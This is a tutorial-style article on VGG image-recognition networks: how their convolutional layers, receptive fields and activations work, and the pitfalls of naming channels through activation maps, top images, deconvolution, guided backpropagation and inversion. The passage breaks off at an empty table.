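# Reading the intermediate activations of VGG image networks as parts of images

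## VGG and its intermediate activations

VGG is a family of image-recognition networks named after the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford. Each network receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each of 1,000 categories, such as "kit fox" or "mousetrap". In between, it computes millions of other numbers, layer by layer, called intermediate activations. When these are plotted over the photograph, many groups of them seem to have high values wherever the picture contains a particular thing a person can name, such as an edge, a patch of fur, or a wheel. Naming such a group is a claim about the network, and the claim can be wrong in more than one way.

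Simonyan and Zisserman introduced the VGG family in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) to test whether deeper networks recognise images better. They kept everything except depth as uniform as they could, so understanding one VGG layer is enough to understand nearly all of them.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights (three by three in VGG). The layer places a filter over one corner of its input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and outputs the result. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole input.

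Suppose a patch of six by six pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, shows a bright vertical bar three pixels wide. From left to right, the pixels change from dark to bright at the bar's left edge and back to dark at its right edge. Suppose also that the filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, with a bias of zero.

```
patch           filter     sums           after ReLU   after pooling

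0 0 1 1 1 0     -1 0 1     3  3  0 -3     3 3 0 0      3 0
0 0 1 1 1 0     -1 0 1     3  3  0 -3     3 3 0 0      3 0
0 0 1 1 1 0     -1 0 1     3  3  0 -3     3 3 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0                3  3  0 -3     3 3 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0
0 0 1 1 1 0
```

In the top left position, each row under the filter reads 0, 0, 1. Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows sum to 3. Over the middle of the bar, every value is 1, so the left and right columns cancel and the sum is 0. At the bar's right side, the rows read 1, 1, 0 and the sum is −3. This filter detects vertical edges that go from dark to bright.

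The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The flat middle of the bar and its right-hand edge, whose sums were 0 and −3, both become 0. A zero may therefore mean that the input had nothing to do with the filter's pattern, or that it was the pattern's exact opposite. Papers often write relu4_2 for the values after this step, and anyone reading a plot should check whether it shows values from before or after the ReLU.

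The last step in the example is max-pooling, which divides the grid into two-by-two squares and keeps the largest number in each, halving the grid's height and width. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture, describe the benefit as invariance to small shifts. The invariance is only partial. If the bar moves one pixel to the left, the pooled grid stays the same, but if it moves one pixel to the right, both of its columns contain only 3s.

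VGG differs from the toy example in two ways. In the example, the grid of sums shrank from six to four because the filter cannot extend past the border. VGG surrounds each layer's input with a ring of zeros, so the grid keeps its size. A VGG filter also spans the full depth of its input. In the first layer the depth is three (red, green and blue), so a filter has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights plus the bias. In the last convolutional layer the depth is 512, so a filter has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights plus the bias.

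Each filter produces its own grid of numbers. Here, a channel is one filter and its outputs at all positions, an activation is one of those outputs for a given image, and an activation map is the whole grid for that image. Papers also call a channel a filter or a unit.

VGG's weights were learned from data, not written by hand. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows on a small scale how a filter can be learned. It applies an edge detector with two weights, 1 and −1, to a simple picture to get an edge map. Then it gives a new layer random weights and adjusts them step by step to shrink the squared difference between the layer's output for the same picture and the edge map. After ten steps in one run, the weights were about 0.99 and −0.99.

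### The layers of VGG-16

Simonyan and Zisserman publicly released two networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are named for their number of layers with weights. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. VGG-19 has three more convolutional layers. VGG-16's convolutional layers form five blocks, each ending with a max-pooling layer. The name conv5_3 refers to the third convolutional layer in the fifth block.

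| Block | Convolutional layers | Channels per layer | Grid of each map | Receptive field in pixels, layer by layer | Pixels between neighbouring activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 3, 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 10, 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 24, 32, 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 60, 76, 92 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 132, 164, 196 | 16 |

The convolutional layers have 4,224 channels in total. For a single image of 224 by 224 pixels, these channels hold about 13.5 million activations, nearly half of them in the first block. That is too many to inspect one at a time, so people usually ask what a channel responds to rather than what a single activation means.

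The fifth pooling layer outputs 512 maps, each seven by seven. The first of the three fully connected layers takes these as a single list of 25,088 numbers. The three layers output 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 numbers respectively, and each of the final 1,000 corresponds to a category. The first fully connected layer has about 103 million of the network's 138 million weights, while all 13 convolutional layers together have fewer than 15 million.

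Earlier networks had used larger filters, up to 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer. Simonyan and Zisserman kept to three-by-three filters because three such layers in a row cover the same area as one layer of seven-by-seven filters, with fewer weights. If every layer has C channels, the stack needs 27C² weights instead of 49C². It also applies the ReLU three times instead of once.

### Receptive fields

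The receptive field of an activation is the square of input pixels that can affect it. At conv1_1 it is simply the area under the filter, three pixels wide. Deeper in the network it grows, because each filter reads activations that already depend on several pixels. Two quantities are enough to follow the growth: the width of the receptive field, and the step, meaning the distance in input pixels between neighbouring activations. Both start at 1 for the pixels themselves. For a layer whose filter or pooling window is k wide and moves s positions at a time,

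new width = old width + (k − 1) × old step

new step = old step × s

In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Araujo, Norris and Sim derive an equivalent rule that works from the output back to the input, and a closed formula that sums the same terms.

The receptive field of conv2_1 can be calculated from the pixels up. The two layers of block 1 each add 2, taking the width from 1 to 3 and then 5. The pooling layer has k = 2, so it adds 1, which makes 6, and doubles the step to 2. Conv2_1 then adds 2 × 2, which makes 10. For conv5_3, the width after the fourth pooling layer is 100 and the step is 16, so each layer in block 5 adds 2 × 16 = 32, giving widths of 132, 164 and 196. *Visualizing and Comparing AlexNet and VGG using Deconvolutional Layers* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) gives the same two results in its table of every VGG-16 layer. Araujo and colleagues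 list 212 for the network, but that is the width after the fifth pooling layer, and using it for conv5_3 makes the square too large.

The same arithmetic gives the position of each receptive field. Counting columns from zero, the activation in column j of conv5_3 has a receptive field that runs from pixel 16j − 90 to pixel 16j + 105, with its centre at 16j + 7.5. Stretching the 14-by-14 map over the image gives each activation a 16-pixel tile with the same centre as its receptive field, so the map lines up with the image. But the receptive field is 196 pixels wide and the image only 224, so for all but four of the 196 positions in the grid, part of the field extends past the border, where there is only padding.

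A bright tile on a conv5_3 map makes it more likely that the cause lies under the tile, but doesn't prove it. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field reach the activation by more routes through the layers than pixels near the edge, and influence it more. Araujo and colleagues report that the measured influence of pixels follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the centre.

### Training, results and present use

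Simonyan and Zisserman trained the networks on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection, each with one of 1,000 category labels. Training adjusted all the weights together to raise the score of the correct label. It made 74 passes over the photographs, and a single network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors. In the runs that gave the best results, they also varied the scale, resizing each photograph to between 256 and 512 pixels on its shorter side before cutting out a random 224-pixel square. Some squares contain only part of an object but keep the same label. A network that can recognize a car from a wheel and a strip of door will do better on such squares. This is a plausible reason why some channels respond to parts, though Simonyan and Zisserman did not test it.

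In 2014, the annual ImageNet contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct category was not among a network's five best guesses. The Oxford team averaged the outputs of seven networks and reached an error of 7.3 per cent, second to Google's GoogLeNet at 6.7 per cent. The best 2013 entry without outside training data had an error of 11.7 per cent. The team won the contest's other track, which also asked for a box around the object, with an error of 25.3 per cent.

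Newer designs have since replaced VGG for recognising images. Transformers, a type of network first built for language, have dominated computer vision since 2021, according to Li and colleagues. VGG is still used in training image generators. *Deeper Deep Learning*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture slides, reports that the VGG paper had 150,000 citations by October 2025 and that "perceptual loss", a standard tool for this training, refers to these networks.

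A perceptual loss measures how far a generated image is from a target image by running both through a frozen VGG network and averaging the squared differences between their activations in chosen layers. According to *Physics-Informed Temporal U-Net for High-Fidelity Fluid Interpolation* (2026), this loss suits turbulent flow because it gives a low value to two frames with the same texture but slightly displaced vortices, whereas a pixel comparison would penalize the displacement. *3D Multi-View Stylization with Pose-Free Correspondences Matching for Robust 3D Geometry Preservation* (2026), which transfers the look of one picture to a 3D scene, supervises content with one layer of VGG-19's fourth block and style with the average and spread of each channel in four layers.

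VGG is no longer the obvious choice for perceptual loss, but it still works well. For satellite maps of land temperature, *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) reports better reconstructions with VGG-19 than with ResNet-50, a later and deeper network. For brain scans, *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* (2026) replaced VGG-16 with a network trained on medical images and found modest but consistent changes. *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) still uses VGG-16 as a baseline beside two much newer networks. These results are good evidence that VGG's activations, taken a layer at a time, track differences that matter to people, but weak evidence about any one channel, because the loss adds up differences over all the channels and would work just as well if no channel represented anything we could name.

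### Why the activations invite names

Two facts about VGG make it possible to ask whether a channel represents something in the image. Work that uses VGG's activation maps depends on both.

In the textbook demonstration above, the target was an edge map, so the layer learned to detect edges. VGG's training set has no targets for its intermediate layers. Each label names one category for a whole photograph, without marking parts or positions, and applies only to the final scores. A channel in conv4_1 came to respond to a pattern because doing so helped the scores, or as a by-product. Some channels still match nameable things. Yu and colleagues arranged image patches so that those with similar activations lay close together. At conv4_1, the neighbourhoods they examined held slanting lines and arcs, animal fur, and the surface of water. At conv5_3, they held cars, insects and dogs' faces. The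 Georgia Tech slides include a related result, in which a network trained only to classify scenes developed object detectors without any object labels.

VGG's designers did not assign meanings to its channels, so finding a channel that matches wheels is a discovery about the network. For the same reason, a match is not guaranteed, and a channel may respond to something for which there is no word.

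The convolutional layers keep the picture's spatial layout, which the fully connected layers give up. A filter applies the same weights at every position, so if a wheel moves to the right in the photograph, the high activations move to the right in the map, apart from border effects and small irregularities introduced by pooling. A high activation therefore means the same thing anywhere in the map, and a reader can stretch a channel's 14 × 14 map to the size of the photograph and lay it on top to see where each activation belongs.

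### What "this channel represents a wheel" claims

The statement that a channel represents wheels combines three claims, about the channel's response, selectivity and use, and each needs different evidence. Someone might make this statement after laying a conv5_3 map over several photographs of cars and finding the bright tiles on the wheels.

Response means that the channel's activation is high when a wheel is present. Testing for it requires a set of pictures with wheels, a threshold for "high", and a count of how many of the wheels pass it. Yu and colleagues give evidence of this kind from patches of cars. They picked the conv5_3 channels with the highest activations on those patches and, for each channel, showed images reconstructed from the patches in the whole validation set that activated it most. The images showed wheels for two of the six channels, car windows for three and part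 of a bonnet for one. But they chose the examples themselves, and a handful of patches doesn't show how often the channel misses a wheel.

A channel is selective for wheels if it responds to little else, so testing selectivity requires pictures without wheels. If one patch in a hundred contains a wheel, and a channel responds to 90 per cent of the patches with wheels and 5 per cent of the rest, then in 10,000 patches it responds to 90 with wheels and 495 without. Only about 15 per cent of its responses are to wheels. Someone who tested the channel only on cars would have wrongly concluded that it was selective. The patches with the highest activations, like those Yu and colleagues used, help somewhat because they come from the whole dataset and could have shown something other than wheels. But they leave out moderate activations, where the channel may also respond to something else.

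The network uses a channel's response if that response affects what the network does next. A channel could respond to every wheel and nothing else, but if the weights applied to its output are close to zero, removing it would barely change the score for "sports car". Or the weights might be large, but other channels might carry the same information, so that removing this one changes little. A channel may also matter a great deal to the output without matching any word. Activation maps can't show whether the network uses a channel, because they record what the channel computed and not what the later layers did with it. Testing this requires changing the channel's output and measuring what happens to the scores.

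## Plotting activations and finding the images that cause them

People usually name a channel in two stages. They plot its activation map for a photograph and notice that the high values lie on something familiar. Then they search a dataset for other images that activate the channel strongly. The code is short, but every step involves a choice, and some common choices make a channel look more meaningful than it is.

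### Preparing the image

A VGG network's activations are only worth reading if its input has the same size and scale as its training images. The documentation for *vgg16*, the copy of VGG-16 in the software library PyTorch, describes the preprocessing. It resizes the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, crops the central 224 × 224 pixel square, and divides the pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. It then subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation.

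The page offers two sets of weights, which need images normalized with different spreads. For the default set, the spread is about 0.23, so the red value of a white pixel enters the network as roughly 2.2. The other set was trained on images prepared as the VGG paper describes. Its spread is 1/255, so the same value enters as 132. An image prepared for the first set but fed to the second has less than a fiftieth of the contrast it should have, and the program raises no error because the array has the right shape. The second set also lacks usable weights for the fully connected layers, so it produces activation maps but no category scores. Testing whether the network uses a channel therefore requires the first set.

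A photograph with sides in the ratio 3:2 is resized to 384 by 256 pixels, and the crop then removes about half its area. The activation map covers only the remaining square, so stretching it over the whole photograph puts high activations on the wrong objects.

### Recording a layer

The next step is to save a layer's output while the network runs. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, does this by defining a second model with the same input and weights as the first, but which returns the output of every convolutional and pooling layer. The chapter's example runs a photograph of a cat through a small network that distinguishes cats from dogs, which produces nine arrays, one per layer. In VGG-16, the array for conv5_3 holds 512 grids of 14 by 14 numbers.

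Which layer to record depends on the size of the image parts one wants to label. *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (2018), which describes a method for labelling image patches automatically, used only conv3_1 to conv3_3 of VGG-16, where receptive fields are 24 to 40 pixels wide. Patches from the first layers were too small to classify, and patches from the last layers took in most of the image and held too many attributes for a single label. Activations in conv5_3 may be hard to label for the same reason, but the layer may still be usable because most of the influence on an activation comes from an area much smaller than its receptive field.

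Plotting a channel's activations for one photograph shows where the channel responds in that photograph, but little about what it responds to in general. *Interpreting what convnets learn* in Deep Learning with R, the R edition of the same chapter, reports that the cat photograph activated every channel in the first layer but left more and more maps blank in deeper layers. A blank map means only that the photograph lacked the channel's pattern. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and kept the activations at one random position in each, away from the borders. This samples a layer's behaviour far more widely, but it doesn't keep a full map for any photograph. Most people plot maps for a few photographs and then search many more for top images, the ones that give a channel its highest activations.

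### Drawing the maps

A layer's maps can be shown in one picture by drawing each channel as a small grey image and placing the images side by side. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) drew the 256 maps of one layer this way, in a 16 × 16 grid that updated live from a webcam. Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The maps are in arbitrary order, so neighbouring maps need not be related.

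The webcam let them change the scene and watch how the activations changed. Although ImageNet has no category for faces, channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer kept responding to faces when their size, pose or lighting changed. It also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions.

Activation plots most often mislead through the way they turn activations into brightness. Channels have very different ranges, so on a shared scale a few strong channels would make the rest nearly black. The code in Deep Learning with Python therefore rescales each map separately. It subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by 64, adds 128, and clips the result to the range 0 to 255.

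The rule produces the same picture for a conv5_3 map with one activation of 20 and 195 zeros as for a map with one activation of 0.1 and 195 zeros. Both pictures have one square at 255 and the rest at 123, so they don't show that the first activation is 200 times as strong as the second. The cut-off also hides differences within a map, because every activation more than about two standard deviations above the mean comes out equally bright.

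Rescaling each map separately is fine for showing where a channel responds. To show how strongly it responds, it is better to divide the channel's activations by a single number for the whole dataset, such as the channel's highest activation on any image, so that weak responses look weak.

A 14-by-14 map is too small to compare with a photograph by eye, so the next step is to enlarge it. Copying each activation into a block of 16 by 16 pixels keeps the coarseness visible. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between activations with weighted averages. The smooth outlines this produces seem to follow objects, but the map still has only one activation for every 256 pixels.

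With interpolation, the size of an outline depends partly on the strength of the response. Around a lone activation, the interpolated value falls steadily to zero over 16 pixels in each direction. For objects of the same size, the outline is therefore 16 pixels wide if the activation is twice the display threshold and about 29 pixels wide if it is ten times the threshold.

### From one activation back to its pixels

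Suppose that in a photograph of a car, the highest activation in a conv5_3 map is in row 7, column 4, counting from zero, and seems to lie on the front wheel. With a step of 16 pixels and a receptive field of 196, the tile covers rows 112 to 127 and columns 64 to 79 of the cropped image. The receptive field covers rows 22 to 217 and columns −26 to 169, where the 26 negative columns are padding. The tile covers 0.5 per cent of the image, but 66 per cent of the image's pixels could have affected the activation.

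Undoing the crop and then the resizing gives the same place in the original photograph. If the photograph was 1,200 by 800 pixels, the resizing shrank it by a factor of 3.125, and the crop then removed 80 columns on the left and 16 rows at the top. The centre of the tile is near column 474 and row 424 of the original photograph.

The part of an image that causes an activation is usually larger than the tile and smaller than the receptive field. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured its size for two networks with AlexNet's design. For each channel, they took the images that activated it most and placed a random patch 11 pixels wide at about 5,000 positions on each image, one at a time. Where the patch changed the activation a lot, the pixels under it mattered. After the last pooling layer, the receptive field was 195 pixels wide in theory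 but only about 70 in practice, with a spread of about 20 pixels between channels. After the first pooling layer, it was 19 pixels wide in theory and 18 in practice.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain why the gap widens with depth. In a stack of n layers whose filters are k wide and have equal weights, the pixels' influence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). The curve widens in proportion to √n, while the receptive field grows in proportion to n.

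The same reasoning gives an estimate for VGG-16. A layer with step s adds s²(k² − 1)/12 to the square of the standard deviation. If we treat pooling as averaging, the total at conv5_3 is about 700, so the standard deviation is about 26 pixels. Two standard deviations on either side of the centre span about 106 of the 196 pixels. This is only a rough guide, because trained filters don't have equal weights and Luo and colleagues found that training widens the curve.

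In the car photograph, the wheel arch, the road and part of the door could all have contributed to the activation. We can also use the method of Zhou and colleagues to check a single photograph, covering the wheel to see whether the activation falls, then covering the road instead.

### Keeping the highest activations

Most displays highlight only activations above a threshold. A fixed threshold, such as 10, is easy to apply but treats channels unequally, since it might mark one channel's maps all over and never mark another's. Bau and colleagues, who studied a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes, gave each channel its own threshold t, which the channel exceeds at 1 per cent of all positions in all images:

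P(activation > t) = 0.01

A 224-by-224-pixel image has about 500 highlighted pixels on average, the area of a square 22 pixels wide. An image that strongly activates the channel can have many more, and most images have none.

The top 1 per cent of activations has to be taken across the whole dataset. Taking it within each photograph would highlight part of every photograph, including those that contain nothing the channel responds to. Even across the whole dataset, the rule marks 1 per cent of the total area for every channel, including channels with no clear pattern. If sky fills a tenth of all pixels, a perfect sky channel can therefore mark only a tenth of the sky.

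### Searching for top images

Finding a channel's top images means running the network over a dataset, recording the channel's highest activation in each image and where it occurs, and sorting the images by that activation. The display shows the first few images, often cropped to the receptive field around that position. This ranking favours small, distinctive things, while sorting by the average over the map favours textures that fill the picture.

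The dataset limits what the search can find. Yu and colleagues used the ImageNet validation photographs, most of which show one main object. Zhou and colleagues used 200,000 images, about half of them scenes and half objects, so that the search would have a fair chance of finding a channel for walls or grass.

They then paid online workers to name what each channel's top 60 images had in common. The workers also marked the images that didn't fit and chose one of six levels for the name, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. Three images that the channel responded to very negatively were hidden in the set, and workers who failed to mark them couldn't submit an answer.

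In each layer, about 60 per cent of the channels had a name that fitted more than three quarters of the images. Among those channels, colours and simple elements were common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. About 40 per cent of the channels failed even this lenient threshold, which allowed up to 14 exceptions among the 60 images.

### What people see in each layer

The patch maps that Yu and colleagues made for VGG-16 show a similar progression, from textures and simple shapes at conv4_1 to subjects such as cars at conv5_3. They treated the activations of all the channels at one position as a description of the corresponding image patch, then used t-SNE to place patches with similar descriptions close together on a plane.

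The most active conv5_3 channels for the car patches responded to parts such as wheels, but those for the dog patches responded to dogs with different appearances or poses. Labeling every channel in this layer as a part detector would therefore be wrong for some of them.

Some of the contrast between the two layers comes from patch size. A conv4_1 patch is 60 pixels wide and can show fur but rarely a whole dog, whereas a conv5_3 patch covers most of the photograph. Yu and colleagues also filled the gaps on the plane with the nearest patches, which makes the groups look more continuous than they are in the data, and they enlarged only three regions per layer. Their maps are good evidence that similar patches have similar descriptions at conv5_3, but weaker evidence about single channels, because each description uses all 512.

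Deeper layers also have more zeros. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, measured the percentage of activations in VGG-16 that are zero after the ReLU, over 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The table gives each layer's average.

| Block | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 31 | – |
| 2 | 34 | 52 | – |
| 3 | 48 | 49 | 70 |
| 4 | 65 | 71 | 87 |
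| 5 | 77 | 80 | 93 |

An average conv5_3 map has only about 13 non-zero activations out of 196. If the proportions are similar in a scene-trained network, a threshold at the top 1 per cent keeps roughly the highest seventh of the non-zero activations.

Yu and colleagues compared the same measure in VGG-16 and AlexNet and found more zeros in VGG-16's high layers. They took this as a sign that the deeper network is better at removing unrelated information. *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017), a paper on hardware for training networks, found that the layer-by-layer pattern in VGG and several other networks was very similar to AlexNet's, so the difference is probably only in degree. Hu and colleagues instead took the zeros as a sign that the network has more channels than it needs. The count alone isn't enough to decide between these interpretations, because a channel that outputs zero on most photographs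 may be a precise detector of something rare or may be nearly useless.

### The rest of a channel's range

Top images show only a channel's highest activations. The 50,000 validation photographs give each conv5_3 channel 9.8 million activations, so a threshold at the top 1 per cent would highlight 98,000 of them. A display of nine top images shows nine of those 98,000, or fewer than one in 10,000.

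Yosinski and colleagues found two channels whose top nine images were misleading. One channel's were all dogs' faces, but in the live picture it also responded to flowers on a blanket. Channel 151's were all human faces, but it also responded to a cat and lions. Top images also show things that often appear alongside whatever activates the channel. If most boats in a dataset are on water, the top images for a water channel may include many boats.

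*Feature Visualization* (2017) recommends looking at dataset images across the whole range of activations. In its example, a synthetic image computed to make one GoogLeNet channel respond strongly looked like the top of a dog's head. More varied synthetic images and photographs from the dataset suggested that the channel responds to fur texture instead, and one photograph showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

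When a channel's synthetic image is unreadable, its top images can sometimes show what it responds to. In *Peeking inside Convnets*, the blogger auduno found some channels like this in VGG-S, a smaller relative of VGG-16. Their top images showed that one responded to grids and others to out-of-focus backgrounds or close-ups with a shallow depth of field.

A plot of the whole range of activations is more informative than either. Bau and colleagues drew one for a conv5_3 channel that seemed to detect aeroplanes, using its highest activation in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs of aeroplanes and 1,000 of other things. The aeroplane photographs produced much higher activations as a group, but the two groups overlapped. A cut-off at 23.4 classified 85.6 per cent of photographs correctly, averaged over the two groups.

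## Turning activations back into images

A top image for a conv5_3 channel is a patch up to 196 pixels wide, and most of it may have nothing to do with the channel's response. Covering parts of the patch one at a time shows which pixels matter, but not what pattern in them matters. Researchers have therefore devised ways to compute a picture from the activations themselves. Deconvolution traces a single activation in one photograph back to the pixels. Inversion searches for an image that reproduces all the activations of a layer. Gradient ascent builds a synthetic image that makes a chosen channel respond as strongly as possible, without starting from a photograph. A clear picture from these methods is not necessarily a good explanation of the activations.

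### Tracing one activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used deconvolution on an eight-layer network modelled on AlexNet. The program first runs a photograph through the network and keeps records, called switches, of which position held the largest value in each max-pooling square. It then sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one under study, and works back towards the pixels with three operations.

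1. Unpooling puts each value back where the switch says the maximum was and fills the rest of the square with zeros. If the square held 1, 4, 0 and 2, the pooled value was 4, and unpooling gives 0, 4, 0 and 0.
2. Rectifying replaces negative values with zero, since the activations of the layer below are never negative either.
3. Filtering multiplies each value by the weights of its filter and adds the result to the area the filter had read.

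In the vertical bar example, an activation of 3 maps back to three rows of −3, 0, 3, which form a dark-to-bright edge where the photograph had one.

Zeiler and Fergus projected each channel's nine highest activations in this way and showed the results beside the image patches that produced them. For one channel in the fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass in the background of each one. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have named the channel after the objects in the foreground. To check the method, they moved a grey square across a few photographs and found that the activations in a map dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection.

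Deconvolution is close to computing a gradient, which measures how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. The two methods differ in how they pass a signal back down through a ReLU. Let y be the ReLU's input when the network processed the photograph, and R the signal arriving from the layer above.

gradient: pass R on if y > 0, otherwise 0

deconvolution: pass R on if R > 0, otherwise 0

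guided backpropagation: pass R on if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the other two rules. The table shows all three applied to the same numbers.

| y | R | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
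| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backward ReLU is the rule that blocks negative values of R. R is negative for values that would lower the activation under study, so the rule keeps only the evidence for the channel's response.

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no pooling layers and therefore no switches. Deconvolution without switches gave readable patterns for the lowest three layers but nothing recognisable higher up. They attribute this to higher channels responding to more varied inputs, which no single pattern can represent. When they added pooling to the trained network to obtain switches, guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them. It also gave cleaner pictures than deconvolution on a network trained with pooling from the start.

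In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared the methods on VGG-16 and judged guided backpropagation the sharpest. They then applied it to four networks with error rates from 41.8 per cent (AlexNet) to 23.4 per cent (ResNet-101), and noticed that the more accurate networks gave more sharply focused pictures. They took this as a sign that such pictures help explain a network's performance, which would follow only if the pictures depended on how the network reaches its answer.

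### Why the picture hardly depends on the class

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested how much these pictures depend on the chosen class in VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, they traced back the score of the winning class, then the scores of randomly chosen classes. The gradient gave noisy pictures that changed greatly with the class, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation gave clear pictures that stayed almost the same.

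They repeated the comparison on 10,000 ImageNet images, tracing back two random classes for each image and measuring the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other methods. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The alteration changed the gradient's picture a great deal but barely changed the other two.

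Their explanation is that deconvolution and guided backpropagation partly recover the input. The argument starts from a network with random weights, which can't have learned anything about cats. For one patch y of the photograph, guided backpropagation draws

Σ max(Vᵢ, 0) × wᵢ, summed over the filters that responded to y

where wᵢ is a filter and Vᵢ is the weight that connects its output to the class score. A filter responds when its product with the patch is positive, so the filters in the sum all lean towards the patch. In every other respect they differ at random, and the differences cancel out. What is left looks like the patch.

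If a two-pixel patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond, and their average is (1, 0), the patch itself. The backward ReLU keeps the weights V from being negative. If the two filters had weights of 1 and −1, the sum would be (0, 2), which is orthogonal to the patch. Mixed signs like these are why the gradient of a random network is noise. The class enters the formula only through V. Once the negative weights are gone, changing the class changes how much each filter contributes, but with many filters the sum still points towards the patch.

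Deconvolution has no condition on y, so it also adds in the filters that didn't respond. In the example, all four filters sum to (0, 0). Max-pooling mostly makes up for the missing condition. A position that didn't respond holds zero after the ReLU, so it is rarely the maximum in its square, and the switches send the signal back mainly through positions that did respond. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in a random three-layer network, where deconvolution produced noise until they added a pooling layer, which made the cat appear. Pooling doesn't fully replace the condition, and they suggest that this causes the odd texture in deconvolution's pictures.

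Small filters make the image easy to recover, because a few hundred random filters can cover the possible patterns in a small patch fairly well. A random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units recovered a small picture less well than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

In a trained VGG-16 the recovery is only partial, because the filters have specialised and let little through from patches without edges, for example. This filtering happens in the convolutional layers, since guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture with those layers trained and the fully connected layers random as it did with the whole network trained.

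Nie and colleagues traced back class scores rather than single channels, and a projection from conv5_3 skips the fully connected layers, so their measurements don't show that two channels at the same position would give the same picture. But the signal still passes through up to a dozen layers where the same recovery of the input image can take place. A crisp outline of a wheel may therefore reflect little more than the wheel in the photograph. Anyone who relies on such a picture should repeat the projection from other channels at the same position, and again with random weights. If the wheel still appears, the picture is not evidence about the channel. Covering parts of the photograph with a grey square, as Zeiler and Fergus did, is a better test because it measures the activation itself.

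### Inversion

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, asked how much of a photograph one can rebuild from a layer's activations alone. Let Φ₀ be the list of all the activations in the layer for the original photograph, and Φ(x) the same list for another image x. Inversion looks for the image that minimises

range(x) + smoothness(x) + C × ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

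The last term measures how far the activations are from the target, as a fraction of the target's size. The first two terms are the image prior, which favours images that look like photographs. The prior is needed because a layer discards information, so many images fit the activations about equally well, and some of them look like noise.

The range term keeps pixels from becoming extreme. It raises each pixel's distance from the mean colour to the sixth power, scaled so that a typical distance of 80 adds a penalty of 1 and the maximum allowed distance, 160, adds 64. The smoothness term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A jump of 10 between two pixels adds 100, but the same change in two steps of 5 adds only 50, so the term spreads changes out. Without the squaring, both would add 10, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that isolated spikes then appeared in the image.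 Squaring removes the spikes but blurs the image somewhat.

The search starts from random noise. At each step, the program runs the current image through the network, computes how the total would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels slightly to lower it. It does this 300 times, shifting the image at random by a few pixels each time to make the result crisper, and then 50 more times without the shifts. The constant C sets how much the activations count relative to the prior. For VGG-16, C is 300 up to conv4_3, 100 at conv5_1, 20 at the next two layers and 1 for the fully connected layers.

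They tested the reconstructions on AlexNet with 100 photographs. With a large enough C, the mismatch in activations stayed between 10 and 20 per cent even for the deepest layers. With a suitable C for each layer, the network usually gave more than 80 per cent of the reconstructions the same label as the original. The search therefore works roughly as intended, and differences between a reconstruction and its photograph mostly reflect information the layer has lost.

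The table shows what they recovered from VGG-16.

| Layers | What the reconstructions keep | What they lose or change |
|---|---|---|
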